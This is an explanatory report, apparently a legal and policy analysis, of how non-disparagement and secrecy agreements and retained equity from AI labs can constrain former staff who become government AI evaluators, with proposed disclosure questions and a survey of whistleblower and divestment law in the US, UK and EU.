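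A recruit from Anthropic can therefore tell an agency that such a promise exists. It is less clear whether the recruit can criticise Anthropic. The company promised not to enforce old agreements against people who raise concerns about safety, which would probably cover a finding like Dwyer's about computer intrusions. It might not cover criticism of the company's lobbying or its handling of personal data. Anthropic did fully release at least one former employee from a concealed non-disparagement agreement, so a recruit can reasonably ask for the same. Anthropic also said it would keep honouring its own obligations under mutual agreements, so a senior recruit may have received a promise of silence as well as given one. The agency needs to know about both.

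A recruit's memory is an unreliable guide to what they have signed. Google DeepMind's ban on criticism was in the papers staff signed when they joined. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who objected to Google's military contracts, resigned in October and decided to speak despite the ban. She also made her employment contract public (Steinhorn, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026). Her colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar lifetime clauses (Ette Media, *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'*, 2026). Many had presumably forgotten the clause or never noticed it. Barnes, similarly, was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could claw back her equity.

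The *Washington Post* reported the DeepMind dispute on 3 November 2026. The newspaper had seen a contract in which the ban continued indefinitely after employment, according to a Polish account, Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). Dozens of staff had joined an internal discussion of the contracts. Radar Digital noted that nobody has disclosed how many people the clause covers.

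Besides giving its assurance about former staff, Google said that contracts for new staff no longer extend the ban beyond employment. It had not updated the older contracts, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. A Google spokesperson also said the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

That may soon change. On 1 December Steinhorn wrote that Google was looking to amend existing contracts retroactively. This comes from one newsletter sympathetic to the staff's union drive, and it gives no wording or date. Even if Google goes ahead, it might amend the contracts of current staff and overlook former staff, the people an agency would be hiring. Liguori's research found no other leading lab with such a restrictive clause. That may be true of contracts now in use, but OpenAI's old exit agreement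 also lasted for life, and it put equity at risk.

| Company | Where the ban on criticism appeared | Could signers mention it? | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | General release signed on leaving | No | Dropped from standard papers in May 2024; most signers freed, but not those with mutual agreements |
| Anthropic | Severance agreements and some employment contracts outside the US | Not under at least some agreements; now yes | Removal from standard papers began in June 2024; no enforcement against safety concerns |
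| Google DeepMind | UK employment contracts | Liguori published hers; no secrecy clause reported | New contracts no longer extend the ban past employment; older ones unchanged as of November 2026 |

A researcher who left DeepMind without signing an exit agreement could truthfully tell an agency that they had none, and still be under a lifelong ban. The agency therefore has to ask for hiring papers as well as exit papers. It also needs the country and dates of employment, because two people who did the same job for the same company may have signed different terms. OpenAI's case shows that the agency must also request the rules governing equity, which obliged departing staff to sign a release.

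The questions should also cover employers before the most recent one. When Irving explained that he had never been under a non-disparagement agreement, he volunteered that he had a time-limited non-solicitation clause with Alphabet, Google's parent company. He would not have had to mention it if he had been asked only about OpenAI.

### What government forms ask

Standard disclosure forms often miss these clauses because governments designed them mainly to find financial interests. Senior American officials file a public report, Form 278e, which has a part headed "agreements and arrangements". The statute behind the form lists only four kinds of agreement: future employment, a leave of absence, continuing payments from a former employer, and continuing participation in a former employer's benefit plan. Dwyer would have to list her equity elsewhere on the form, but she could omit her non-disparagement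 clause without giving a false answer.

Less senior staff whose duties could create conflicts usually file a confidential report instead, Form 450, which covers much the same kinds of agreement. Some staff file neither. A separate form for people entering federal employment has long included a question about whether an employer recently fired them, or whether they left a job by mutual agreement because of specific problems. If a former Anthropic employee answers yes, the agency has good reason to ask about a severance agreement, which the form does not cover. Federal ethics rules let an agency add its own confidential form with the approval of the Office of Government Ethics, and this is probably the easiest way to fill the gap.

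The British institute is part of a government department, and its staff are civil servants. The Civil Service Management Code requires them to declare business interests and shareholdings that they could further through their official position. That requirement does not cover a contractual duty to keep quiet about a company. A manager could still ask about such a duty under the general rules on conflicts of interest, but would have to know that such clauses exist.

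The EU's rule is the broadest. Under Article 11 of its Staff Regulations, a candidate must use a specific form to report any actual or potential conflict of interest before recruitment. A promise not to criticise a company that the EU AI Office supervises fits that description. But the rule works only if the candidate recognises the promise as a conflict. Someone who has forgotten the clause, or whose lawyer has called it unenforceable, may leave it out in good faith. The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who must make their declarations of interests public. An expert who mentioned a secret agreement there would reveal it to everyone, including the lab.

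### A questionnaire for recruits

An agency can avoid most of the difficulty by first asking for facts that no secrecy clause is likely to cover, namely where the recruit worked, when, and in which country. If it keeps a file of the standard contracts that labs have used, the agency may be able to tell from those facts which clauses to expect. It can also ask a lab for its standard contracts without naming a recruit, which protects anyone who has not yet told colleagues about the move.

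Next, the agency should offer every recruit from a lab a session with an independent lawyer, who acts for the recruit and reports nothing to the agency without the recruit's permission. Because every recruit gets the offer, accepting it doesn't reveal whether someone has signed a secret agreement. OpenAI's secrecy clause allowed signers to consult an attorney, and other such clauses probably do too. If the papers are secret, the recruit or the lawyer can ask the lab for written permission to show them to the agency. One former OpenAI employee got permission to speak about an old agreement by emailing human resources.

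The agency can then put the following questions, before the appointment becomes final:

1. Which AI developers have employed you, paid you as a contractor or adviser, or given you equity? Give the dates, the country and the legal name of the company that signed the contract.
2. For each one, please supply your offer letter, employment contract, confidentiality agreement, equity documents, any exit, severance or settlement agreement, and any later changes. Which of these have you lost or never received?
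3. Have you ever agreed to limit criticism of the company, its staff, its investors or its products, even when the criticism rests on public information? When does that limit end?
4. Does any agreement restrict your use of what you learned at the company, as well as your disclosure of it?
5. Does any agreement stop you from revealing its terms or its existence? You may answer "I need advice or permission before replying" to this or any other question.
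6. Must you tell the company if a government body asks you for information or orders you to provide it?
7. Has the company made promises to you in return, such as a promise not to criticise you?
8. Do you hold or expect to receive any equity, deferred pay or severance? Can the company cancel it, take it back, buy it from you or stop you from selling it?
9. Has the company said that it will not enforce a term, or released you from one? Please supply the exact words and say who sent them.
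10. Is there any document that the company has asked you to sign and that you have not yet signed?
11. Will you tell the agency within a week if any of these answers changes?

The third question avoids the word "disparagement" because some people think it means only insults or falsehoods. A recruit who assumes, as Barnes did, that factual criticism doesn't count might honestly answer no if asked about disparagement. The question also covers any agreement the recruit has ever made, not just duties still in force, so that recruits don't have to decide alone whether an old promise still counts. The agency's lawyers can decide that once they have the text.

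The agency should store the contracts with confidential personnel records and limit who can read them. If it released one by mistake, for example when answering a public records request, the lab might blame the recruit.

### Signs that an answer is incomplete

An agency can spot some missing documents from a recruit's employment history. Someone who left OpenAI between 2019 and May 2024 and kept vested equity probably signed the general release, because the company's rules made the equity depend on it. If that person reports signing nothing on departure, the agency should ask again, though the answer may be true, since OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested units. A recruit who received severance pay but supplies no severance agreement has probably left something out. The same is probably true of one who joined DeepMind in London before the recent change and sends only papers from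 the last week of the job.

A recruit's documents may be incomplete. An exit agreement may refer to an earlier confidentiality agreement as an exhibit that is missing from the recruit's copy. An email that frees someone from particular provisions is of limited use without the agreement it refers to, because other duties may remain. If two recruits who left the same lab in the same year describe different terms, one of them may have negotiated a special arrangement or may be misremembering the papers.

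A recruit's reply can also be ambiguous. "I'm not under any restriction" might mean that the recruit never signed, that the company has released them, or that a lawyer thinks the clause is unenforceable. The corrections to the canaries post included examples of the first two, and Barnes had also received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. The agency should find out which one the recruit means, because they put an official in very different positions. It should also check what a recruit means by "just the standard NDA", because OpenAI's exit papers were standard at that company too.

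The agency should not at first hold a blank or delayed answer against the recruit, who may be trying to obey a secrecy clause. It should ask the lab, on the recruit's behalf, for permission to see the signed papers and set a date for the reply. Until the agency has seen them, it can keep the recruit off work that involves the old lab.

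## Whether the terms can be enforced against a regulator

Suppose Karen Dwyer's old lab lets the agency see her exit papers, and they contain all the terms OpenAI once used. A court would probably refuse to enforce those terms when she reports wrongdoing or answers a subpoena. Her position is weaker when she publishes an ordinary critical evaluation, which is what the agency hired her to do.

American judges normally enforce promises, but they can refuse if the harm to some public policy outweighs the interest in enforcement. The Supreme Court applied this test in *Town of Newton v. Rumery* (1987). Bernard Rumery, a New Hampshire man, had promised not to sue the town that arrested him in exchange for the prosecutor dropping the charges. The Court enforced the promise by five votes to four. Justice O'Connor agreed that courts should decide such cases one at a time, and added that whoever relies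 on the promise must show that the signer was not coerced. She considered the signer's knowledge and experience, whether he had a lawyer, how serious the threat against him was, and whether the other side had a legitimate purpose.

If Dwyer's lab copied OpenAI's methods, she could cite a seven-day deadline and a threat to $2 million of equity. The lab would answer that she was a well-paid professional who could have consulted a lawyer. O'Connor was writing about bargains with prosecutors, so a court might not place the burden of proof on a private employer. Under a balancing test, Dwyer would also learn the result only after she had spoken and the lab had brought a claim.

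### Reporting a violation

The most useful American precedent for an agency is *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Astra USA, Inc.*, decided in 1996 by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces workplace discrimination law, was investigating sexual harassment at Astra. The company had made at least eleven settlements in which employees promised not to assist people who filed charges. A former employee told an investigator that she had relevant information but could not share it because of a confidential settlement. The EEOC contacted 90 employees and only 26 replied, although nobody proved why.

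The court applied the balancing test from Rumery and held that a promise not to communicate with the EEOC is void. It reasoned that the right to talk to the agency protects the public, so an employee cannot sell it to an employer. Its reasoning covered both current and former employees and allowed them to volunteer information without waiting for a subpoena. Astra also could not use its confidentiality clauses to keep relevant information from the EEOC, including the full text of a settlement. That would help a recruit who is afraid to show an agency a secret agreement.

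Astra argued that it no longer read its agreements as barring people from talking to the agency. The First Circuit found this concession too narrow and too late, because the wording had already discouraged people from talking. An agency could make the same argument against a lab that claims, after a dispute has begun, that it never meant its clause to cover regulators.

The decision binds federal courts only in part of New England and in Puerto Rico, so a judge or arbitrator in California could decline to follow it. It also involved the EEOC, which Congress had given a duty to investigate, whereas the American AI centre tests models under voluntary agreements. The ruling protected people who gave information to an agency and did not address what the agency's own staff wrote afterwards.

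A lab could also bring a trade-secret claim against Dwyer without relying on any contract. Section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter protects any individual, including a former employee, who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects disclosures in court papers filed under seal. It does not list British or EU officials as recipients. The immunity applies to liability under "trade secret law", so a lab could still sue for breach of the NDA, and Dwyer would have to rely on the public-policy argument.

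The same section requires employers to mention the immunity in any confidentiality contract made or updated since May 2016. A company that leaves out this notice cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee under the federal trade-secret statute. An agency's lawyer should therefore look for the notice when reading a recruit's contracts.

A newer California law, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models. They may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's own safety rules. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and Paul Hastings' *California enacts new AI safety and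 transparency laws* stresses that the protection covers only these employees. SB 53 does not mention former employees. Dwyer trained models, so she may not have qualified even before she left.

A court would probably read "covered employee" to mean only a developer's own staff, because the law requires developers to post notices in their workplaces and run an internal reporting channel for covered employees, which makes sense only for people who work there. But the definition doesn't say whose employee the person must be, so a lawyer could argue that it includes Dwyer, whose job is now to assess such risks. Her new boss would then be a permitted recipient, as "a person with authority over the covered employee".

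Her finding about computer intrusions might fall outside SB 53 in any case. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. A cyberattack is on the list if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, but Dwyer's team found that the model helps human intruders. An older California provision, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is broader. It protects reports to a government agency about any suspected violation of law, even when reporting is part of the employee's job. SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 in force, but that section is also written for employees and their employers, so Dwyer would have to persuade a court that it still restrains a company she has left.

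A pending federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would fix much of this. It expressly covers former employees and contractors, and protects them when they tell a regulator, a law enforcement agency or Congress about a violation of federal law involving AI, or about a failure to respond properly to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. No contract could waive those rights, and no arbitration clause could delay a claim. The ban on retaliation extends to "post-employment" conditions, which might include a former employee's access to share sales. Senators introduced the bill in May 2025, but it was still with its first committee in mid-2026, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, supporters will have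 to reintroduce it.

British law is more helpful to former staff. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer that would prevent a "protected disclosure". The Act's definition of a worker includes someone whose employment has ended. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information shows one of several kinds of failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety. The failure need not be the employer's own, and it need not have happened yet if it is likely to. Dwyer's finding could therefore qualify if she reasonably believed that releasing the model would probably lead to crimes.

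A worker can make such a disclosure to an employer or a legal adviser with few conditions. Ministers keep a list of "prescribed" bodies that can receive disclosures directly, and a British agency should check whether it is on the list for AI matters. A disclosure to anyone else must meet stricter tests, including that it was reasonable in the circumstances and not made for personal gain.

In November 2026 the British government announced further limits on NDAs, which *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents as a way to stop companies silencing victims to protect perpetrators. From January, victims of crime or workplace harassment will be able to speak freely, according to *Andy Burnham moves Nda changes for victims from January* (Carter, 2026). The MP Layla Moran, who had pressed the prime minister to act, notes a promise of plans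 for freelancers and fans next year in *NDAs must never be used to silence victims* (2026). None of these measures would release a former Google DeepMind researcher from a lifelong promise not to criticise the company's models.

A second announcement that week, the Ministry of Justice's *New protections will stop powerful figures silencing scrutiny* (2026), might help more. In it, the government backed legislation to protect whistleblowers, academics and others from abusive legal action. A lab that sued an official merely to frighten others might breach such a law. Whether the law would also cover a claim under a contract the official had signed will depend on how it is drafted.

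In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers people who report information they acquired in a former job. Under Article 21, someone who had reasonable grounds to think a report was necessary to reveal a breach of EU law is not liable for breaking a restriction on disclosure. This protection applies to claims for breach of secrecy and for disclosing trade secrets. Under Article 24, an employer cannot remove these rights by contract, including by an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act, from August 2026 under its original timetable.

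According to its recitals, the directive also applies to EU officials when the breach occurred outside their employment with the EU. If Dwyer joined the EU AI Office, she could report through the proper channels that her old lab had hidden a serious incident it was legally required to disclose. But the directive would only cover her if she was reporting a breach, and a lab can develop a model with worrying capabilities without breaking any rule.

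| Law | Does it cover former employees? | What the person must be reporting | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1833(b), US | Yes, it covers any individual | A suspected violation of law, where the report reveals a trade secret | American officials, an attorney, a court under seal |
| SB 53, California | It does not mention them | A catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, some people inside the company |
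| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, US (not passed) | Yes | A violation of federal law, a substantial and specific danger, or a lapse in security | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, some people inside the company |
| Section 43J, UK | Yes | A crime, breach of legal duty, danger to health or safety, or similar failure | Employer, legal adviser, prescribed bodies; others under stricter tests |
| Whistleblower Directive, EU | Yes | A breach of EU law within its scope, including the AI Act | The company's internal channel or an official one; the public under stricter tests |

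The British and EU protections are weaker if the contract sends disputes to arbitration in San Francisco, as OpenAI's old release did. An arbitrator there might not apply section 43J or the directive, and the shares at stake would be in an American company. An official in London or Brussels might successfully resist an order in the local courts but still lose the equity.

### Testifying

Dwyer is safest when she is compelled to testify. American courts do not enforce private promises to withhold evidence that a court or Congress has ordered a person to give, and a company that used a contract to keep a witness from testifying could be charged with obstruction. OpenAI's release also made an exception for valid orders, so Dwyer would be safe if she answered only the questions she was asked.

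The protection is less certain when Dwyer testifies by invitation, as agency officials usually do. For contracts made since 2019, section 1670.11 of California's Civil Code voids any term that waives a person's right to testify about the other party's alleged crimes or sexual harassment. It applies when a legislature or an agency requests the testimony in writing, as well as when the person is subpoenaed. But a legislator's question about the quality of a lab's safety testing would not normally involve either subject. The simplest remedy is for the agency to ask the committee to subpoena Dwyer, even if she is happy to attend.

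California law also protects statements made in legislative, judicial and other official proceedings, which is a strong defence to claims such as defamation. In breach of contract cases, courts consider whether applying the protection would serve its purpose. In *Wentland v. Wass* (2005), a California appeal court refused to apply it to a man accused of breaking a settlement by repeating allegations in court papers. A court could likewise refuse to apply it to a witness who had promised silence.

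In Britain, evidence to a parliamentary committee has better protection, whether or not the committee compelled it. The Bill of Rights of 1689 prevents courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament, so a lab could not base a claim on what Dwyer told a select committee. In 2018, the Court of Appeal temporarily stopped the *Telegraph* from reporting allegations against a businessman, partly because the complainants had signed NDAs. The same privilege protected Peter Hain when he then named the businessman, Philip Green, in the House of Lords. However, it does not cover a witness who repeats the criticism to reporters outside the proceedings.

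### Advising colleagues

An internal memo is unlikely to lead to a claim, because the lab will seldom learn of it and would struggle to show that it lost money. Some of the law also favours Dwyer. If she tells her superiors about a suspected violation at her old lab, she is giving information to an agency, much as Astra's former employees did, and it would be odd if she lost the protection they had by joining the agency. In Britain, a warning about a crime or a danger can be a protected disclosure, and it qualifies most easily when made to an employer, which the agency now is. Section 43J would then arguably void her old lab's clause as far as it barred the warning, although courts usually apply the section to the employer whose conduct is in question.

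Much of a former lab employee's advice to her agency will not be a report of suspected lawbreaking. She might tell a colleague that the lab's evaluation team is too small, or suggest a test because she remembers how the lab trained an earlier model. The first comment criticizes the lab without pointing to any obvious wrongdoing. The second uses confidential information, and section 1833(b) of the federal trade-secret chapter offers no immunity unless she suspects a violation of law. Another part of section 1833 prevents the chapter from restricting lawful activity by an American government body. That may protect the agency's use of what she tells it, but it does not cancel her own NDA.

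Section 1905 of the federal criminal code also makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets they obtain through their official work, unless the law authorises it. This duty covers what the lab gives the agency for testing, and it might still apply even if the lab waived Dwyer's old NDA.

### Publishing a critical finding

Almost all these laws apply only to reports of wrongdoing or danger, and an evaluator's normal findings may show neither. Suppose Dwyer's team publishes three results about her old lab's new model: it helps intruders, it is worse than a rival at refusing dangerous requests, and the lab's safety report gives too little detail for outsiders to check. The first result may show a danger. The second probably shows no violation unless some law sets a standard for refusals. The third is a judgement about quality, and could be fair even if the report meets every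 legal requirement.

Under English law, a protected disclosure must contain enough factual detail to show one of the listed failures, as the Court of Appeal explained in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018). A test result would meet that standard more easily than an opinion that a document is thin. Publication must also satisfy the stricter tests for wider disclosure. One of these can be met if the person has already told their employer substantially the same thing, so Dwyer's internal memo might help to protect the later report. She would still have to show that publication was reasonable. The EU's whistleblower directive allows a person to go public if official channels have failed to act or if there is an imminent danger to the public. Its drafters did not have in mind an agency that routinely publishes evaluations.

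The agency therefore needs a different argument, and the obvious one is that the report is the agency's own speech. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that public employees who speak as part of their official duties are not speaking as private citizens under the First Amendment. The government has in effect commissioned what they say. On that reasoning, the evaluation is the speech of the agency, which made no promises to the lab.

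This argument has some force, but *Garcetti* concerned a prosecutor who said his office had punished him over a memo. The Court reduced the Constitution's protection of employees from their government employer. It was not asked whether an employee who writes a report has broken a private promise. Dwyer chose the words, and a broad clause may also forbid indirect criticism or helping others to criticise. No American court appears to have decided whether an official's work for a regulator breaches a non-disparagement agreement with a former employer.

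Publishing the report under the agency's name, without listing authors, would still help. The lab would have to show that Dwyer was responsible for a disparaging passage, and a court might hesitate to make the agency reveal who drafted what. But the head of testing would find it hard to stay anonymous, since he or she may have to present the report. Anonymity also hides from the public that a former employee worked on it.

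### Whether official immunity reaches a contract claim

Federal officials have broad protection from being sued personally over their work. Under the Westfall Act of 1988, a person who seeks money for injury or loss caused by a federal employee's "negligent or wrongful act or omission" on the job generally has to sue the United States instead of the employee. If the Attorney General certifies that the employee was acting within the scope of the job, the government takes the employee's place in the lawsuit. The government has not agreed to pay for some wrongs, including defamation and interference with contracts, so a company that brings such a claim can end up with nobody to sue.

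Dwyer would argue that these words cover her because the lab's loss came from a report she wrote as part of her federal job, and that the lab should not escape the statute by calling its complaint a breach of contract. The lab would reply that Congress was dealing with torts, which are wrongs such as negligence or defamation that do not depend on a promise. Its claim rests on a promise Dwyer made voluntarily, for her own benefit, before the government hired her. The lab probably has the better reading of the statute, but a court might treat the claim as a tort if the lab's real complaint is damage to its reputation. There seems to be no reported decision on facts like these.

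An older immunity comes from court decisions rather than a statute. In *Barr v. Matteo* (1959), the Supreme Court protected a federal official from a libel claim over a press release because fear of personal lawsuits might make officials timid in their jobs. That concern applies just as much to Dwyer. But extending the immunity to contracts would be a large step, because it could let anyone escape inconvenient private promises by taking a government job.

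The Westfall Act covers claims for money, not injunctions. If the lab asked a court to stop Dwyer from working on the evaluation, the government could argue that the order would in effect restrain the United States, which nobody may sue without its consent. Courts have accepted that argument where a judgment against an official would prevent the government from acting. The argument would be weaker against an order that left the agency free to publish the evaluation and barred only Dwyer from working on it.

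Arbitration complicates both arguments. The Westfall Act's procedure for replacing the employee with the government as defendant was written for courts, and it is unclear how it would work before a private arbitrator. Dwyer might have to ask a court to halt the arbitration, and she would need the agency's support. It would be sensible for her to settle that with the government's lawyers before she starts work.

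Britain has no equivalent of the Westfall Act for contract claims, and a British agency could itself be sued. Under English law, a person who knowingly persuades someone to break a contract can be liable for inducing the breach. An agency that had read Dwyer's non-disparagement clause and then told her to write a critical report would know it was asking her to break the clause. It could argue that its public duties justified the instruction, which is a good defence but apparently untested in this setting. EU officials have a separate immunity for what they say and write in their official capacity.

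None of these immunities stops a lab from leaving Dwyer out of a share sale, because the lab can do that without bringing a claim. She would have to sue and prove why the lab excluded her. Whistleblower laws in Britain and the EU forbid many forms of retaliation against former staff, and an exclusion might count as one, but these laws would protect her only if her report was a protected disclosure.

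### Speaking privately

Dwyer has the least protection when she gives an opinion over dinner, at a conference or to a reporter she knows. The agency did not ask for these remarks, so she can't claim that they were official or that an immunity covers them. The First Amendment restrains the government and generally does not stop a private company from enforcing a contract. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed a man to seek damages from newspapers that had broken a promise to keep his name secret, even though what they printed was true.

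British and American law both protect certain disclosures to a lawyer. California law limits agreements that stop people from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, but a regulator who says their former lab is careless about safety is not necessarily describing an unlawful act.

An official's private speech can be hard to separate from her official speech. If a reporter calls Dwyer about a published evaluation and she explains a result, she is probably doing her job, but if she adds that the lab was always sloppy, she has gone beyond it. The agency can reduce the risk of confusion by sending press questions through its own office and by telling her in writing which public appearances are part of her duties.

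### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta, which runs Facebook and develops AI models, made the best-known recent attempt to enforce a promise like Dwyer's. Sarah Wynn-Williams was a director of global public policy there from 2011 until the company fired her in 2017. She agreed in her severance papers not to disparage Meta. According to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*, Meta says she accepted arbitration along with a $780,000 payout.

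In March 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams published *Careless People*, a memoir that accused Meta executives of cruel behaviour and described efforts to win favour with Chinese officials. Within days, an emergency arbitrator found that Meta was likely to win its claim and ordered her not to promote the book or disparage the company. Meta did not first have to prove at a full hearing that she had broken her non-disparagement agreement, or that anything in the book was false.

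She nevertheless testified before a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 about Meta's dealings with China, but the order continued to restrict what she could say elsewhere. A regulator could similarly be able to answer a legislator's questions but not to explain those answers to a reporter.

Wynn-Williams sued Meta in federal court in California in June 2026. *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that her complaint alleged Meta was seeking $50,000 for each breach. At that rate, 16 breaches would cost more than the whole payout. The complaint also alleged that company representatives attended her public appearances and photographed her, and that Meta objected to her silent appearance on a festival panel because it included critics of the company. She asked the court to set aside the order and the severance agreement, which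 she says she signed under duress. Law360's *Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order* reports that she also relies on the First Amendment. She will have to overcome the usual rule that the amendment restrains governments, not companies.

Meta responds that she took a large sum in return for a promise and then broke it. It told Ortutay that the book was "divorced from reality" and full of false claims, and that the lawsuit was a way to sell copies. It also said that an arbitrator had already ruled that the book broke the agreement. That overstates how far the case has gone, since Law360 describes the decision as preliminary. The two sides argued over the decision before a federal judge in August 2026. In late November, the interim order that an arbitrator had made in an emergency more than 20 months earlier still prevented her from discussing the book, according to Bot Mutiny's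 *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report.

Sarah Wynn-Williams was never a regulator, so several of Dwyer's best arguments were not available to her. She was speaking for herself, in a book she stood to profit from, and no agency had told her to write it, so no court could treat the memoir as government speech. Meta also paid for her silence, whereas OpenAI's departing staff signed only to keep what they had already earned. A lab that had used OpenAI's terms would therefore find it harder to present the agreement as a fair exchange.

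The same procedure would apply, however. An arbitrator could order Dwyer to stop criticising the lab while the harder questions about immunity and public policy were still undecided, and an agency that needed to publish within weeks could not wait for the answers. Federal courts review arbitrators' decisions on narrow grounds, so a mistake about public policy might be hard to correct. If her contract set a fixed sum for each breach, she could ask for a ruling that the amount was an unreasonable penalty under California law, but each further breach in the meantime would add to what she might owe.

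The effect on Wynn-Williams went beyond what the order required. In an essay quoted in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026), she described rehearsing sentences and stopping herself before she spoke. She has an interest in presenting Meta as harshly as possible, but the reaction is believable in someone facing a claim for each remark. An evaluator who became as guarded might soften a finding without anyone at the agency noticing.

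In a lecture in London that November, she argued that insiders at AI companies need protection from such contracts. She urged Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to broaden the ban on NDAs and make it retrospective. Bot Mutiny could not tell from the *Guardian* report whether Burnham's changes would apply to old agreements.

The order silenced Wynn-Williams, but her publisher had not signed her severance agreement and was able to go on promoting the book. An oversight agency would not be a party to Dwyer's contract either. It could publish her evaluation even if an arbitrator had ordered her not to discuss it, though it might have to send someone else to explain the results.

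## Removing the financial tie

Karen Dwyer's legal defences would not stop her old lab from cancelling her units or leaving her out of the next tender offer. The possibility alone may influence her, even if the lab never acts. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that a harsh report would cost her the $2 million of equity. That is an expected loss of $100,000, more than half of a $180,000 government salary.

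Divestment ends this threat because a company cannot cancel or block shares she no longer owns. But she may be able to sell private shares only when the company allows it.

### Vested and unvested equity

Employees usually forfeit unvested equity when they leave, so an agency rarely has to deal with it. Jacob Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months when he resigned in 2026, and he told Axios that staff have to stay for six months before their stock vests. He left before he owned any shares, so Anthropic had none to cancel and could not punish him by excluding him from a sale.

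Coxon still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. If he had joined an oversight agency, that equity would have been a conflict of interest in any evaluation of OpenAI. It might also have been one in an evaluation of Anthropic, since a damaging finding about one company can help its closest competitor.

A friendly lab might offer to vest a recruit's remaining shares early, but this can backfire in the United States. If a former employer makes a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning about the government job, federal ethics rules generally bar the new official from matters involving that employer for two years. Early vesting could therefore prevent Dwyer from evaluating her former lab.

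### When an official has to sell

Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars executive branch employees from taking part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own financial interests. The holdings of a spouse or minor child count as well, so Dwyer could not solve the problem by giving the shares to her husband. An official can keep the shares by staying out of the matter, which is called recusal. The appointing agency can also grant an exemption if the holding is too small to affect the official's integrity, but a $2 million holding would almost certainly not qualify.

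An agency can require an employee to divest if recusal would take away work central to the job or if no colleague could readily take over, according to *Prohibited financial interests*, a section of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). In the regulation's example, an Air Force employee who owns $33,778 of stock in an engine maker is being considered for a post developing a new fighter, and the Air Force can make selling the stock a condition of the promotion. The case for requiring Dwyer to divest is clearer, because she owns nearly 60 times as much and would lead the tests of her old lab's models.

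An agency can also issue a general rule against holding shares in certain companies, if holding them would make a reasonable person question the agency's impartiality. An agency that expects to recruit often from AI labs would benefit from such a rule. Recruits would know the condition before they applied, and a lab could not take one person's divestment as a sign of hostility.

Once an agency orders a sale, the employee normally has at most 90 days to complete it. eCFR's *Executive Branch Financial Disclosure, Qualified Trusts, and Certificates of Divestiture* (2018) sets a similar limit of three months for commitments in an ethics agreement, the document in which an official promises to resolve a conflict. Both rules allow more time for "unusual hardship", and for most staff the agency's own ethics official can grant the extension. The regulation gives the example of a nominee who would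 forfeit any profit by selling within six months. Someone who cannot sell shares until the company arranges a sale has at least as good a case for an extension. The official remains recused in the meantime.

European and British rules also allow an agency to require a sale. The EU's Staff Regulations bar officials from keeping an interest in a company under their institution's authority if it might impair their independence. British civil servants must follow their department's instructions on keeping or disposing of shares that their position could affect.

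### How Beth Barnes got rid of OpenAI equity

Barnes, of the testing organisation METR, tried to remove her financial tie to OpenAI although no rule required it. In 2024 she wrote, in the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, that she had sold all her OpenAI equity the year before to minimise any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. She would have sold sooner, but opportunities came only intermittently. OpenAI did not allow her to donate the equity, put it in a donor-advised fund (an account that holds money for later grants to charity) or give it to another employee. As a substitute for selling, she made a legally binding pledge in September 2021 to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity. At least 15 months passed before she could sell.

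She could make the pledge without anyone's permission, and it reduced what she personally stood to gain by four fifths. It would be less useful to an official. If Dwyer made the same pledge, she would still have a personal interest of $400,000, enough to keep her off her old lab's evaluation under section 208. The lab could also still cancel the whole holding. Most of the loss would then fall on the charity, but Dwyer may still want to prevent it if she cared enough about the charity to promise it $1.6 million.

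OpenAI has since begun to allow donations of eligible shares, so Barnes's account describes its old rules. Another private lab could still have similar ones. A blind trust would not avoid them. Federal law generally requires assets placed in such a trust to be free of restrictions on their sale, and Dwyer would know what the trust owned until the trustee managed to sell it.

### The certificate of divestiture

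An official who sells shares to comply with ethics rules may face a large tax bill that they would otherwise have put off for years. Congress created the certificate of divestiture to let such officials postpone the tax. Under the U.S. Code's *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements* (2010), the seller owes tax only to the extent that the sale brings in more than they spend on approved replacement investments, which are US government bonds and diversified funds. The seller has 60 days to buy them.

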